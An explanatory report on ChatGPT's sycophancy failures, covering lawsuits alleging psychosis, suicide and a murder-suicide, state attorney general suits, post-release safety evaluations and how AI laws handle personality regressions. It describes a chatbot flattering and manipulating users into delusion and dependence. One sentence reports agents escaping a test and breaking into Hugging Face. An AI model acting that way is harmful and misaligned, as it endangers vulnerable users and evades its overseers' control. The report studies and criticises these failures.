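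Someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed a cosmic truth has no reason to press the thumbs-down button, and their hours of daily use look like satisfaction. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that ChatGPT manipulated them over several months until they became psychotic. In such cases the complaint usually comes from a relative, or from the user after recovering, and by then the developer may have changed models twice. Other users stay exposed until then. GG, the version that OpenAI restored in place of HH, was in use for about 100 days.

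OpenAI could have looked for the problem without waiting for complaints. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were then searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not yet for self-harm or distress. Raine's parents allege that the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Both accounts may be accurate, because software can score every message without anyone reading the scores. If so, OpenAI had the warning signs but no procedure for acting on them, which is much easier to fix than a technical problem.

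OpenAI had evidence of the danger by 2020, when Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. People were using the technology at the time through the companion app Replika. Krueger told the newspaper that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". That weakens the defence that only release could have revealed the fault.

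### Whether later models are safer

There is fairly good evidence, at least in tests, that GPT-5 responds to mental health problems better than GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families. Dr Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice specific to the condition, but could not pick up harmful patterns across a long conversation. The MIT lab also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, though GPT-5 still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly.

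It is unfortunate that those weaknesses remained, since the lawsuits describe months of conversation and growing dependence. After the Raine family sued, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A spokesperson later said the company had made meaningful improvements there. OpenAI also began searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and offered alerts to parents whose children seemed to be planning to hurt themselves.

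A safer model may still not be safe enough. In October 2026 Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 18, an "unacceptable risk". Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), an article generally unsympathetic to regulation, reports that Oregon cites that assessment in its lawsuit. On more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, the chatbot offered no resource of any kind 25% of the time. With 200 prompts, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true rate on prompts like these is unlikely to be below 19%.

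### The lawsuits at the end of 2026

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court grouped twelve California cases against OpenAI and paused them until a judge took charge of the group (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The petitioners had argued that ChatGPT fostered dependence by remembering intimate details, using human-like mannerisms and showing "heightened sycophancy". OpenAI supported coordination, while Raine's father opposed it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the first eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* later put the number of cases at 19, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe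 four more that lawyers expected to add in October.

One of these cases involves a victim who may never have used the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him that she was spying on him and had tried to kill him. The two estates sued separately, hers in state court and his in federal court, and OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss his estate's suit as a duplicate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He reasoned that whether a model failed to guard against harm to others is a separate question from whether it failed to guard against self-harm. Like the February order, his ruling was procedural and doesn't decide whether ChatGPT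 caused either death.

The families rely mainly on product liability, the law on injuries from defective goods. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says the Raines argue for strict liability, under which they need not prove carelessness, only that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI could argue that a conversation isn't a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the court in a similar case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, let the claims proceed without deciding that question, and the parties then settled. Plaintiffs must also overcome Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. They argue that it doesn't cover features the company designed, such as memory and a human-like manner.

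State lawsuits avoid some of the difficulty of proving what caused a particular suicide, because to win on deception a state mostly has to show that the company misled people. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, eight more states did so on 14 October, and Oregon followed on 17 November, seeking at least $2 billion. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) write in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the October suits accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent.

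That accusation of intent is the hardest part to reconcile with what is known about HH. The quick withdrawal suggests a mistake. But return visits had counted in HH's favour, and OpenAI kept GG despite knowing that it flattered people too. Keeping a known fault because the alternative is a less capable product is different from designing a product to trap people, but a jury might give that difference little weight. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied to the October suits that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

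California's own suit, filed on 16 November, is about a break-in rather than a chatbot's manner. Agents that escaped from a test in July broke into the AI company Hugging Face (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

### What the attorneys general asked for

Seven of the ten states that have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users had first asked it to make changes. In December 2025 they were part of a group that wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Attorneys General, 2025). The group gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to 16 changes. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the signatories.

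Several of the requests match the stages of an update closely:

| Stage | Request |
|---|---|
| Before release | Test for harmful sycophancy and commit to publishing the results before the rollout |
| Before release | Let outside researchers evaluate the model and publish without the company's approval |
| Deciding to launch | Keep revenue targets separate from safety decisions, and name the executives responsible |
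| After release | Log incidents publicly, with a target such as 24 hours for responding to high-risk outputs |
| After release | Publish figures on complaints about sycophancy, and the changes made to training in response |
| After release | Recall the product if the company can't stem dangerous outputs |
| After release | Tell users directly if they have been exposed |

Under these terms, OpenAI would have had to test HH for sycophancy before launching it in April 2025, and to write to the people who had used it. The request to separate revenue from safety fairly precisely targets the kind of decision that favoured HH, although daily use is not quite revenue. Georgetown Law (2025) had proposed both that separation and a recall procedure a month earlier, in a list of interventions.

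The requests have three weaknesses. The attorneys general define a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, which covers every factual mistake a chatbot makes. A company that had to notify users of each one would send so many notices that nobody would read them. The attorneys general also set no limit on sycophancy, so a company could run the test, publish a poor score and launch anyway. Finally, a recall requires a safe earlier version, but when OpenAI in effect recalled HH, it returned users to GG.

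The letter is not a law, but its signatories argue that existing duties apply, such as those to warn of known risks and not to sell defective products. To show that companies knew about the problem, they cite OpenAI's May 2025 account of what went wrong with GPT-4o. That account is among the most useful documents any developer has published about a failed update. Citing it is fair, but doing so gives OpenAI's lawyers a good reason to make the next one shorter.

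### Whether the new AI laws cover a change in personality

Laws written specifically for advanced AI mostly don't address harm done before a fix. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These include theft of model weights that leads to injury, loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

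The words "single incident" exclude nearly everything described above. If an update contributed to 60 suicides in different towns over three months, the deaths would exceed the threshold, but each would be a separate event, so the company would probably not have to report them to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on catastrophe. Its reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, but that doesn't help when companies have no duty to report.

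The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a much lower threshold for reporting. Companies that sign it agree to report serious incidents, which include a single death and serious harm to a person's physical or mental health. They must report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and harm to health within 15. So a company might have to report a suicide in Europe but not in California. The duty applies only if the company has reason to think that its model played a part, though, and in the Raine case OpenAI disputes that its model did. The flattery itself would not be reportable until someone had come to serious harm.

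Laws on companion chatbots are more relevant. California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue. New York has required companion services since November 2025 to detect suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. These laws cover systems that can sustain something like a relationship with the user, which arguably describes ChatGPT. OpenAI could therefore be in breach if an update stopped the crisis referrals from working, but not if it merely made the chatbot agree with everything.

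| Rule | Would flattery alone trigger a duty? | Would one user's suicide? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Almost never |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Almost never |
| EU code of practice | No | Yes, if the company has reason to link it to the model |
| Companion chatbot laws | No | No report of the death, but possible liability if safeguards failed |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how the company applies SB 53 and the EU code. It defines systemic risk by the threshold of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and sorts these risks into four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations and election interference, in which somebody uses a model to manipulate the public, so a chatbot that flatters its own users because of a training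 error doesn't fit the category well.

OpenAI also hasn't set risk tiers for manipulation, though it has for the other three categories. It calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may handle these risks better than tests beforehand. That is reasonable for propaganda, where the danger depends on who is using the model and for what, but for sycophancy, tests before release would work better. A test of 60 prompts could probably have caught HH before launch, while monitoring missed the slower harm for months.

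OpenAI could also choose to apply other parts of the framework to a personality regression. Its internal plan for safety incidents is broader than the law requires and allows for reports from staff, users, regulators and the press. Under the EU rules, OpenAI also updates its published safety report on a model if it has good reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples include a serious incident and further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities. HH changed the model's manner far more than its capabilities, so the post-training example might well not have applied. OpenAI says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but doesn't say they would cover sycophancy.

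A legal duty for this kind of fault would need a trigger that doesn't depend on proving who caused a death, and the repair itself could be that trigger. A company that withdraws or corrects an update because of how the model behaves could be required to publish, within a few days, what changed, how many people had the faulty version and what it is doing for those who may have been harmed. OpenAI did much of this voluntarily after HH. But a company that has to report every repair may choose not to fix a mild fault, and GG, which OpenAI kept for months, would never have triggered the duty.
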